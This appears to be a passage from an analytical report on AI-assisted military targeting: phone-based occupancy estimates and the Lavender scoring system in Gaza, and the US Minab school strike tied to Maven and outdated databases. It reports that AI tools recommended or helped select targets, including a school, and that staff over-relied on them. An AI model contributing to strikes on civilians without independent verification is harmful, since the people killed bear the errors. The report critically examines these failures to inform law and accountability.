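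A better output for a house in the example would be "a one-in-five chance of 25 people, otherwise nobody". A commander could then send a drone to look. But to produce that output, the software would need data on how people had grouped themselves, which phone totals for a block do not provide.

### Dead phones, old lists and late strikes

So far the example has assumed that the block total is right. In Gaza there were several reasons to doubt even that.

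Israel cut the power lines to Gaza, and the only power station there ran out of fuel, so people had trouble charging their phones. Suppose that half of a block's residents have stayed but half of their phones are dead. The towers then register a quarter of the normal activity, and the model estimates 2.5 people in a house that normally holds ten. At the threshold the Post reported, the light would also turn green. A broken tower can similarly make a neighbourhood look as if everyone has left. Towers also locate phones only approximately, so some phones may be counted in the wrong block.

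Many people in Gaza had no phone even before the war, when there were 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions, or about 45 for every 100 people. Comparing phone activity with its pre-war level corrects for this if people with and without phones leave at the same rate, but they may not. Muhammad Shehada, a political analyst from Gaza, told +972 Magazine that no neighbourhood had fully evacuated, because some elderly people, people with disabilities, pregnant women and orphans had nobody to help them leave. Young children and some elderly people are also less likely to carry a phone, so the people who stay may be harder to detect than those who leave.

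The formula in the Post's account could be even less accurate. If the analysts counted each phone as one person and divided by the full population, a district that nobody had left would appear to be 45 per cent occupied. It would turn green when 55 per cent of its residents were still at home. The soldier who described the formula was stunned by how simple it was, and said it did not account for children or for phones that were off or out of power.

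The pre-war figures may also have been out of date. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what looked like operational data in the source code of the military's evacuation website, apparently published by mistake. The data covered all 620 blocks, and the population figures matched a ten-year-old census. According to Sapir, more than a quarter of Gaza's people were born after such a census. A household of twelve with three children under ten would be listed as nine people, before any reduction for evacuation. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or how the military used them, and the lists of residents that +972's sources mentioned may have been more recent.

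A pre-war list of residents omits people who moved in later. One source told +972 that the military bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding there together.

Finally, an estimate can go out of date before the strike. In another case from the April 2024 investigation, intelligence staff understood that a target was at home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then the man had moved to another house with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Even a perfect occupancy estimate at 8 p.m. would have been out of date by 3 a.m., though seven hours was long enough to check again.

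### Is a rough estimate better than none?

Sapir calls the Israeli practice "statistical proportionality" and argues that it breaches the duty to take feasible precautions. Sapir reasons first that forces must look for information about civilians when they can get it. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the international tribunal concluded that commanders must set up "an effective intelligence gathering system".

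The Israeli Supreme Court also required thoroughly verified information when it allowed targeted killings. In 2002, a strike killed the Hamas leader Salah Shehadeh and 14 Palestinian bystanders. A government commission later found that the strike might not have gone ahead if the military had put enough resources into examining the expected civilian harm.

Sapir also thinks the military could probably have obtained better information. Gaza is about 25 miles long and at most 7.5 miles wide, and Israeli drones covered all of it around the clock. Sapir says the military could observe any building within minutes or even seconds. This suggests that a drone could have checked many of the houses, though the military may not have been able to observe every target at once, particularly in the first weeks, when the air force was striking thousands of them.

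Sapir expected the military to reply that nothing more precise was feasible in the early days, and that a statistical estimate was better than no data. The IDF had already made a large part of this argument in January 2025. It said that it used visual surveillance and careful timing whenever feasible, that some phases of the fighting had made certain measures impossible, and that this was "not a violation of the law". It also objected to judging tens of thousands of missions as if each had taken place in a laboratory. An essay in JUSTICE, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, similarly argues that feasibility depends on context, and contrasts this war with Israel's shorter and more limited operations in Gaza.

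This defence is convincing for some strikes. If a rocket crew is about to fire from a house and no drone is free, the commander has to use whatever information there is. The defence is much less convincing if the target is a man asleep at home and the air force could wait until the following night while someone watched the building. It also weakens as a war goes on. According to +972's sources, most of the people the army targeted after the ceasefire ended in March 2025 were low-ranking, and the army was still using the area-based estimates.

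The military also had another rough estimate, the number of people who lived in the building before the war, so the phone data can't be justified merely as better than no estimate. The phone data usually lowered that number. For a weapons store in an abandoned street, the lower number may well be closer to the truth. For a house that the air force attacks because someone is at home, the pre-war number is often better. In the first version of the example, there are 25 people inside, and the pre-war number is 10, while the model gives 5. If families leave or stay together, the pre-war number is exactly right. A commander without phone data might have assumed that the family was at home, and would have been less likely to underestimate the harm.

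The military's other main argument is that it assesses each strike separately. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that its procedures require an individual assessment based on all reasonably available information. It told the Guardian that it used a variety of methods to make the assessment as accurate as possible. The phone model produces a separate number for each building, but the only data it uses about the specific building is how many people lived there before the war. Two houses in the same block with the same number of pre-war residents get the same estimate, even if a drone crew can see children's clothes drying on the roof of one and the other has no roof.

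Sapir accepts that lack of time may excuse some strikes, perhaps many, but holds that a general practice of bombing without seeking obtainable information about civilians cannot be lawful. That seems right. Only the military can say in how many strikes commanders had nothing but the phone-based estimate, and how many of those strikes could have waited.

### When statistics beat the spies

Sapir does not reject statistics in targeting altogether, and cites a success from the Second World War. Allied intelligence reports estimated that Germany was building 1,400 tanks a month. Mathematicians who studied the serial numbers of captured and damaged tanks estimated 246. German records recovered after the war showed that Germany built 245 a month between June 1940 and September 1942.

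The "German tank problem" has a simple textbook version. If factories number their tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an army captures a random few, the highest serial number gives a minimum for the total. The gap between that number and the true total is likely to be about as large as the average gap between the captured numbers. So if *m* is the highest number and *k* is how many tanks the army has captured:

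*estimated total = m + m ÷ k − 1*

With five captured tanks and a highest number of 200, the estimate is 200 + 40 − 1, or 239.

The method suited the Allies' question because they wanted a total, and the serial numbers followed a regular pattern that the Germans did not scramble. A patrol could not have used an estimate of 246 tanks a month to work out how many tanks were behind the next hill. The Israeli model attempts a similar step when it uses the number of people left in a district, which phone data might estimate fairly well, to estimate how many are in a particular building.

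The tank estimate also has its reputation because German records found later confirmed it. Sapir proposes checking the statistical estimate of civilian harm against drone footage and reports from the ground before a strike, then using a count afterwards to correct the formula for different weapons and types of building. A later section describes how to test such an estimate.

### Warnings, and strikes that nobody counted

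Senior Israeli officers had reasons to run such a test. According to media reports that Sapir cites, American officers and people within the IDF repeatedly warned them that the method was inherently inaccurate. One of +972's sources said the army knew the model could make such errors and adopted it anyway. In May 2025, 19 months into the war, two intelligence sources noticed that the army was still bombing homes and killing families while recording the homes as empty or nearly empty.

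In previous wars, Israeli intelligence routinely checked how many civilians died alongside a target, partly by listening to the phone calls of bereaved relatives. +972's sources said the military dropped this check in the current war to save time, at least for junior militants identified with the help of Lavender, a system that scores how likely people are to belong to armed groups. The air force reported whether the building had blown up, and the staff moved on to the next target. According to Just Security, the IDF rarely tried to count the civilian dead even when it reviewed an attack, so its officers could not tell how accurately the model estimated the number of people in a building.

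This is the second part of Sapir's legal argument. It is harder to claim infeasibility here, because a review after a strike is not urgent. Sapir concedes that no treaty clearly requires such a review, but argues that the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians does. Israel's definition of precautions omits that phrase, although the ICRC regards the duty as binding on all states. In a non-binding declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, 88 states have acknowledged the importance of recording civilian casualties.

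The IDF says that its methods of assessing harm "have had high accuracy rates", but it gave no figures and did not explain how it had measured accuracy. Estimates can be accurate for whole neighbourhoods and still be wrong for every house, as in the example. +972 Magazine reported one comparison for a single building, a school where the strike killed three times as many civilians as the number of people the army had estimated were inside. Journalists are more likely to hear about a disaster than about an accurate estimate, so this case does not show how large the error usually is.

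Human Rights Watch sent the IDF detailed questions about its tools in May 2024 and had received no answer by September. In January 2025, the IDF said that it was examining many hundreds of incidents and allegations, and that such inquiries help it correct flaws. The inquiries may well reveal particular mistakes, but investigators who look only at strikes that prompted a complaint cannot work out how often the estimates were right.

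## Lavender: scoring people as members of an armed group

The Israeli phone model estimates how many civilians are near a target that someone has already chosen. In Gaza, that choice reportedly depended in part on Lavender, a system that rates residents by how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. If a man targeted at home is a civilian, killing him brings no military advantage, and the estimate of civilian deaths should have included him as well as his family.

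Most of the public evidence comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), the +972 Magazine investigation that also described the occupancy estimates. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war. Four of them said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, according to a Guardian report republished by Ednews. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. Intelligence staff had reportedly checked a sample of Lavender's results by hand and found them about 90 per cent accurate.

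The IDF rejects much of this account. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the IDF's systems.

### How the scoring works

Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, describe the method in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org. The data include phone locations, records of calls and payments, video footage and family relations. The process has four steps:

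1. Analysts supply data on people they already regard as members.
2. The software looks for patterns that distinguish these people from the rest of the population.
3. It gives each resident a score from 1 to 100 according to how closely they match.
4. Officers set a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a potential target.

Human Rights Watch found support for this description in a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

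The technique is called positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers usually train a classifier on examples of both kinds, such as spam and ordinary email. Here they have examples of only one kind, the known members. Everyone else is unlabelled, a mixture of civilians and members whom nobody has identified. To turn resemblance into a probability, engineers need to know what share of the members they have already found:

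*share of a group who are members = share of the group who are known members ÷ share of such members already known*

Suppose an armed group has 30,000 members and analysts know 2,000 of them, or one in 15. Among 1,000 people with a certain pattern of calls and movements, 40 are known members. If analysts have also found one in 15 of the members with this pattern, then 600 of the 1,000 people are members, or 60 per cent. But intelligence services don't discover members at random, and they may find talkative ones much more easily. If they have already found half of the members with this pattern, only 80 of the 1,000 are members, or 8 per cent. The training data are identical in both cases, so engineers need outside evidence to decide between 60 and 8 per cent.

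A score of 80 does not necessarily mean an 80 per cent chance of membership. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, an article in the Israel Law Review, Wolf (2025) treats the score in one passage as the probability that someone is a militant, but suggests in another that it probably reflects how many suspicious features the person has. Only a calibration test could show how closely the score matches the probability of membership.

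The threshold determines how many people the system marks. Wolf gives an example in which 99 per cent of the people with every suspicious feature are members, but only half of all members have every feature. If there are 30,000 members, a system that marks only people with every feature would find 15,000 of them and wrongly mark about 150 civilians. With a lower threshold, it would find more members but also mark more civilians.

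Officers had a reason to lower the threshold. One told the Guardian that superiors shouted at them to "bring us more targets", according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. The pressure may have started at the top. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, where the chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. If an army lowers the threshold because it has run out of names, the people it adds are those with the weakest evidence against them.

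### What "90 per cent accurate" could mean

If 90 per cent is the share of the list that is correct, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not members.

But "90 per cent accurate" could also describe a test that correctly classifies 90 per cent of members and 90 per cent of non-members. Among a million adults, of whom 30,000 are members, such a test would flag 27,000 members. It would also flag 97,000 of the 970,000 non-members, so only about 22 per cent of the people it flagged would be members.

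| What is 90 per cent | People flagged | Members among them | Others among them | Share who are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The share of the list that is correct | 37,000 | 33,300 | 3,700 | 90% |
| The chance of being right about a member, and about a non-member | 124,000 | 27,000 | 97,000 | 22% |

Accuracy can also mean the share of the whole population that a system classifies correctly. By that measure, a system that flagged nobody would score 97 per cent in this example.

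The reported check probably measured the share of the list that was correct. Staff learn that share when they examine people whom a system has already marked, and Abraham writes of errors in about 10 per cent of cases. The 22 per cent figure therefore illustrates what could happen if a commander heard "90 per cent" and nobody explained what it was a percentage of. It is not an estimate of Lavender's performance.

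A list that is 90 per cent correct would be a remarkable achievement. To find 27,000 of the 30,000 members in the example and wrongly flag only 3,000 other people, a system would have to correctly classify 99.7 per cent of non-members. If the reported list was 90 per cent correct, it contained 33,300 real members, so the two groups must have had at least that many. This is possible, since the IDF says that Hamas alone has tens of thousands of militants. But unless the groups were much larger than that, Lavender must have found most of their members. Alternatively, the people who checked the sample may have used a loose definition of "member".

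The precision of the estimate also depends on the size of the sample. If staff checked 300 people chosen at random, chance alone would leave a margin of about 3.4 percentage points either way, so a list of 37,000 could contain between roughly 2,400 and 5,000 errors. The result would also apply only to the threshold in use at the time.

Later writers have repeated the number without these qualifications. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarian government, refers to a "10% identification error margin".

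### One person on the list

Even if 90 per cent of the list is correct, the chance that a particular person on it is a member may be higher or much lower. Suppose that 30,000 of the 37,000 people have high scores, and 97 per cent of them are members. The other 7,000 are just above the threshold, and only 60 per cent of them are members. The list is still 90 per cent correct, but 2,800 of its 3,700 errors are among those 7,000 people. An officer who assumes a 10 per cent risk of error for one of them understates the risk by a factor of four, because it is actually 40 per cent.

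War can also change what the evidence means. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200 lists signs that could raise suspicion, including frequent changes of phone or address. Suppose that before the war 40 per cent of members changed phones within three months, compared with 5 per cent of other people. A change of phone would then multiply the odds of membership by eight, raising a 3 per cent chance of being a member to about 20 per cent.

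Once the bombing starts, people lose their phones, break them or borrow a relative's. If 60 per cent of members and 50 per cent of other people now change phones, a phone change raises the chance that someone is a member only from 3 to about 3.6 per cent. A model that still uses the pre-war rates would greatly overestimate the chance that a woman who replaced a broken phone is a member. Changes of address cause a similar problem because the evacuation orders make people move.

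An officer who knew why she had changed phones could disregard the change, but a score alone does not provide that particularised data.

### Labels taken from past suspicion

Lavender can learn only from the people whom analysts have labelled as members, and some of those labels may have been wrong. Fortune (2024), summarising the +972 investigation, reports that the training data included civil defence workers, whose job is rescue and firefighting. If the software learns from their phone records, it may give high scores to other rescue workers with the same habits.

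In the West Bank, the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as terrorist groups and detained people merely for belonging to such groups. Human Rights Watch warns that Lavender would be more likely to mark civilians if its engineers used definitions this broad, though it does not claim to know that they did.

The IDF says its tools rely on intelligence that analysts have already "gathered, assessed, and categorized". It presents this as a safeguard, and careful analysts may have removed many errors. But it also means the labels are earlier judgements by the same organisation, some of which may have been only suspicions.

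Errors in the labels can also make the software look more accurate than it is. Suppose staff check 100 marked people against the intelligence files, and the files describe 90 of them as Hamas operatives. If 15 of those 90 are really police officers, clerks or rescue workers with no military role, only 75 of the 100 are members of the armed wing. The check still gives an accuracy of 90 per cent, because the staff and the software both count those 15 as operatives.

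A better check would use evidence not used to train the system, such as captured membership records, and would apply the legal definition of a target. It would also have to include people who scored below the threshold, because a sample of only listed people cannot show how many members the system missed.

### A database, or 20 seconds and a stamp

The IDF calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. In an account last updated in October 2026, it says the database is not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack, and that analysts may not rely on it alone to identify a target. It also says an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Israel has likened the system to a glorified Excel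 sheet.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, if the tool it described was Lavender, because a spreadsheet can hold the names of known members but doesn't find new ones by itself. The accounts of human review are easier to reconcile. The IDF describes what its rules require, while the anonymous officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. Both could be true if officers ignored the rules or their commanders relaxed them. The IDF says the tools reduce the risk of error, but it gives no error rate and does not say how often analysts reject a person Lavender suggested.

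At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five people could do it in about a working week. In 20 seconds, a reviewer has time to notice a woman's name or voice but not to find out why a man changed his phone.

Checking the sex of each person flagged can still remove many errors. If half of the million adults in the earlier example are women and all of the members are men, the test that is right nine times in ten about everyone wrongly flags 50,000 women and 47,000 men. Rejecting all the women raises the share of members among those flagged from 22 to 36 per cent, but every wrongly flagged man stays on the list. If the software already takes sex into account, it will flag few women, and the check will remove far fewer errors.

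The officer quoted by Ednews said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another preferred the machine's output to the judgement of colleagues who were grieving after the Hamas attack of 7 October. Grief can distort an analyst's judgement, but analysts also produced the system's labels.

### What the duty to verify requires

Article 57 requires doing everything feasible to verify a target. Wolf asks what this duty means when software suggests the target, and uses the reports about Lavender as an illustration without assuming they are accurate.

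The article's main claim is that the duty applies long before an officer looks at a name. An army has to decide which groups are lawful targets, choose a method for recognising their members, choose the features that count as evidence, classify each person, and then find that person. A mistake at any of these steps can kill a civilian. Wolf argues that care at one step would be useless if the law allowed carelessness at the next, just as correctly identifying a military factory is useless if the pilot flies too high to tell it from the civilian one beside it.

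Wolf's first precaution for a system like Lavender is to measure its rate of false positives, the people it wrongly marks. If the rate is extremely high and reviewers don't correct the errors, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack. If the rate is lower, the army must consider whether it can feasibly reduce it, for example with better features, a higher threshold or more time for reviewers. On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay or missed targets.

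That comparison requires a measured error rate. Halving an error rate of two in ten spares 100 civilians for every 1,000 people marked, while halving a rate of one in 100 spares only five. Halving a 10 per cent error rate would remove 1,850 people from the reported list of 37,000. An army that has never measured the rate will struggle to show that a further precaution would have been too burdensome.

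Wolf's proposal is ambiguous, however, because the article uses "rate of false positives" in one passage to mean the share of civilians whom the system wrongly marks, and in another to mean the share of marked people who are civilians. For the test in the table, the first is 10 per cent and the second is 78 per cent. A duty to measure the rate would protect civilians much better if it required both figures and the number of people screened.

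Locating a man on the list is a separate source of error. If he has a 90 per cent chance of being a member and a 90 per cent chance of being the person in the house, the strike has only about an 81 per cent chance of hitting a member, assuming the two errors are independent. Human Rights Watch warns that tracking a phone is an unreliable way to track its owner in a war, when people often change devices and numbers.

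New testimony suggests that such errors were common. In *'NAZA'*, Abraham and Szor (2026) describe interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers for a documentary and write that in many cases the target was not there. According to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims*, officers in the film said that the words "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, were enough to trigger an airstrike. The IDF did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The directors regard the killing of civilians as deliberate policy and do not say how many strikes missed their target.

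### Is measuring the error rate enough?

The IDF's position implies that Wolf focuses on the wrong thing. If analysts verify every target just as they would without the software, the accuracy of the whole process matters most. This is a good argument if the analysts investigate each person using other evidence. But the number of errors that remain after review still depends on how many there were at the start. Reviewers who catch half of the mistakes would leave 1,850 civilians on a list that began with 3,700 errors, and 48,500 on a list that began with 97,000.

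Human Rights Watch considers positive-unlabelled learning inadequate for identifying lawful targets, and argues that scoring a whole population replaces the legal presumption of civilian status with a presumption of guilt. The presumption of civilian status can survive if a high score only prompts an analyst to open a file, but the army has reversed it if a high score puts a man on a strike list unless someone finds a reason to remove him.

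Woodcock and Rehak go further and conclude that using such software leads to systematic violations of the law. At any realistic threshold, the software will wrongly mark some civilians, but human analysts will too, and Wolf sees no intrinsic reason for software to do worse. A fair test would compare Lavender's errors with those of analysts who examined the same people without it.

Ben Daniel argues that greater precision in each strike makes it easier to carry out many more of them. Even a favourable result would not answer this objection. If software halves the error rate but produces ten times as many targets, it marks five times as many civilians.

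The rank of the target also affects how much verification the law requires. Schmitt and Schauss would accept more doubt about a valuable target, and Haque would demand more certainty about a minor one, so on either view a commander needs better evidence to bomb a suspected junior fighter than a suspected senior commander. But much of the reported list consisted of junior members, and according to +972's sources, the army gave them the quickest checks.

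## Minab: a school recorded as a military site

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a US cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. US target records still listed the building as part of the naval base next door, although Iran had separated the two about ten years earlier. This error came from an outdated record, unlike Lavender's errors, which come from new guesses about people.

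The Pentagon has not formally accepted responsibility. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that the United States had carried out the strike by mistake. President Trump was still saying "I don't think it was us" in the summer, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Much of the public evidence about what went wrong comes from anonymous officials.

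### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building originally belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Iran fenced it off at some point between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times also found in satellite images that watchtowers had disappeared and three public entrances had opened. The images showed a sports field on the asphalt and blue and pink paint on the walls. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016 and that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

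In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. But that tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years without correcting the entry. Twenty-five senators cited these reports in a July 2026 letter demanding the Pentagon's findings (U.S. Senate, 2026).

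The strike reportedly relied on images that were seven years old. An analyst estimating collateral damage must warn the commander once images are 90 days old. But even images from 2019 should have shown the fence, the entrances and the play area, which all existed by 2017. The building was therefore probably judged to be military before the images were taken.

Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* how a reviewer could look at such a picture and notice nothing wrong. A reviewer who expects to see a base and has no earlier image for comparison has little reason to wonder about a new wall.

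### The strike and the dead

The 28th was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. According to the Associated Press, bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and when the news reached the school, staff phoned parents to collect their children. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes after they left. Several munitions struck at least five buildings in the compound, though the Associated Press could not establish how many hit the school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* puts the number of pupils present at between 170 and 264.

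A collateral damage estimate would probably not have exposed the mistake. The US worksheet does not count the occupants of buildings believed to be military, so an analyst could have applied the method correctly and still left out every child in the school.

Counts of the dead range from 157 to 182. Airwars has identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. A UN mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian officials said in March that at least 175 people had died.

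*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, gives the highest count, citing Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 teachers. The Associated Press gives 168 as state media's figure for all the dead, which would match the top of the Airwars range. Some reports may have mistaken the total for the number of children. The Airwars count is the most reliable of these because it is based on identified people.

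### Maven and the databases behind it

US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The first day's total works out at one target every 86 seconds.

The Maven Smart System helped make this pace possible. Maven, built by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Albergotti reports that it condenses hours or days of work into minutes. It can suggest and rank targets and help match them with weapons. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

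Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, search and summarise documents for Maven. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas the New York Times reported that Claude helps intelligence officers find points of interest but does not directly create targets.

Maven depends on information from older systems. The main one is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on staff entering data by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees it, is years behind schedule in replacing it with a more automated system called MARS. Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. According to the Los Angeles Times, at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data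 were sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

A fixed site can remain in these records for years before anyone considers attacking it. A former senior defence official described the process in an article republished by Reader Supported News. Specialists designate a building as a possible target well in advance, with several layers of oversight, but nobody necessarily reviews it again until a strike is under consideration. At that point there are several opportunities to catch an error:

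1. If the DIA's information is old, intelligence officers should update it with images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures.
2. A commander can ask for target vetting, in which intelligence analysts check that the information supporting a target is accurate and current. US doctrine makes this step optional.
3. In the last 24 to 48 hours, reviewers look at the targets again. If something seems odd, they can have computer vision software compare old and new images.
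4. Staff can check the target against a no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites.

It is unclear whether anyone at Central Command, which was running the war, requested vetting or an image comparison for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told the Associated Press that staff there knew the no-strike list was out of date and that cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had stopped their work on updating it.

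Repeated checks offer little protection against an error in a record if they all rely on that record. If a lawyer reads in a database that a building is a naval facility, and an officer reads the same entry a day later, the officer has not independently verified it. At least one check needs evidence from outside the database, such as a new photograph or a local map.

### The warnings that commanders bypassed

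In July 2026, CNN reported that commanders had received warnings about the old information. The software for developing targets had built-in alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Yuan's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a summary of CNN's findings for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that both MIDB and MARS displayed notices that information about Iranian targets needed updating before use.

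Three sources told CNN that senior commanders went ahead regardless. According to Common Dreams, two of them said the reason was "expediency", because commanders did not want to delay the target lists. Pentagon leaders had been pressing junior officers for targets. Analysts therefore updated the highest-priority targets first, mainly missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats to US forces. Many lower-priority targets, including the school, still had old information when the war began.

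Commanders had good reason to start with the missile launchers, which can move and fire, but they did not have to attack everything else on the first day. A building stays where it is, so they could have postponed the strike until someone had checked the building. The sailors and equipment at a naval base could leave once the war had begun, which is a reason to strike early but also a reason to check the base beforehand. According to the senators' letter, the administration had spent weeks planning.

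By a rough estimate, the job seems manageable. If comparing old and new images takes an hour per target, 50 analysts could check 1,000 targets in 20 hours each. The New York Times reports that the two intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with US military commands. They had other work, and some sites would have taken much longer than an hour, but a check like this could fit into weeks of preparation. The 13,000 targets of the first month would take the same 50 analysts 260 hours each, or six and a half normal working weeks. To check every target before striking it, the military would need more analysts, good automatic checks or fewer strikes.

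The warnings may also have been too general. If they covered Iranian targets as a group, as Yuan's summary suggests, they could not have helped anyone identify the building with a playground. A commander who sees the same notice on hundreds of entries will probably start to ignore it. It would have been harder to ignore an entry stating that the last evidence of military use predated 2016 and that an analyst had reported a school there in 2019.

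### How much of this was AI?

In March, officials and former officers mostly blamed people. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which was probably a common human error. The newspaper compared it to the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

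Albergotti's sources likewise described Minab as a planned target from a list that analysts had compiled over decades. They said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti added that AI would probably not have made this error, because it could have compared the images more closely or searched the internet.

A Bloomberg investigation in September attributed a larger role to AI. According to a political newsletter's summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), Pentagon investigators had cited overreliance on AI as one cause, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated images and staffing cuts. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

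Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

These accounts are compatible. People classified the building as military and failed to correct the entry, and software may have made it easier to act on the entry without checking it. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on what happened inside Central Command because it came six months later and drew on officials involved in the investigation. But the investigators' full findings are still secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much reliance on Maven contributed compared with the other causes. Petraeus may well be right about the final decision, but a human who relies on a false entry can still approve the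 wrong target.

If Maven recommended the site because the database listed it as military, the recommendation added no evidence that it was. Suppose 95 per cent of the buildings the database lists as military really are. A recommendation based only on the listing leaves the chance that the site is military at 95 per cent, so the risk of a mistake is one in 20. An officer who mistook the recommendation for a second, independent source of the same quality would put that risk at about one in 360.

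Albergotti may be right that AI could have found the school. But a program that ranks targets from a database does not search for schools unless somebody designs it to, and staff need to know whether it does. In the Minab case, some staff apparently assumed that Maven was checking the intelligence, while Palantir did not consider this its responsibility.

### What the commanders should have known

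The school was not a military objective, so the first legal problem with the strike concerns distinction and precautions rather than proportionality. According to the reported findings, the strike resulted from outdated information about the building, although Hegseth alleged in March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks.

Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that the duty to verify targets applied in this war as customary law. A commander who received the database entry without any warning could argue that trusting the intelligence agencies was reasonable. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders who approved these targets had a much weaker excuse, because they knew the information needed checking and had time to order a check. Adil Haque called the decision to proceed "inexcusable", though he favours a stricter standard of certainty than most states accept.

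The analyst who wrote the 2019 note knew about the school, the senior commanders knew that their information was old, and the officers who entered the coordinates may have known neither fact. The armed forces as a whole had the evidence they needed but had not given it to the people making the decision. A state can hardly excuse itself by saying that its databases were not connected, although that defence might help an individual officer who had no access to the note.

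The UN mission went further and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes, which is more serious than finding that commanders should have checked more carefully. A war crime normally requires intent or knowledge, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. The bypassed warnings are important evidence because ignoring a known risk is closer to recklessness than failing to notice one. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) also examines the available evidence to determine whether the strike violated the law of war.

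### New checks and an unpublished investigation

Central Command has since worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command has also added more public information to its targeting process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so a false entry can remain there even after Maven flags it.

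The military has not published any test of the new checks. To see what a test should measure, suppose that 10 of 1,000 listed targets have become civilian buildings, and that the software flags 90 per cent of those 10 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990. Analysts then have about 59 flagged targets to examine, 9 of which are civilian buildings. This would greatly help a busy staff, but one civilian building remains among the 941 unflagged targets. If officers take the absence of a flag as proof that a target is sound, nobody will look for that building, and they will repeat the mistake that some Central Command staff reportedly made in February.

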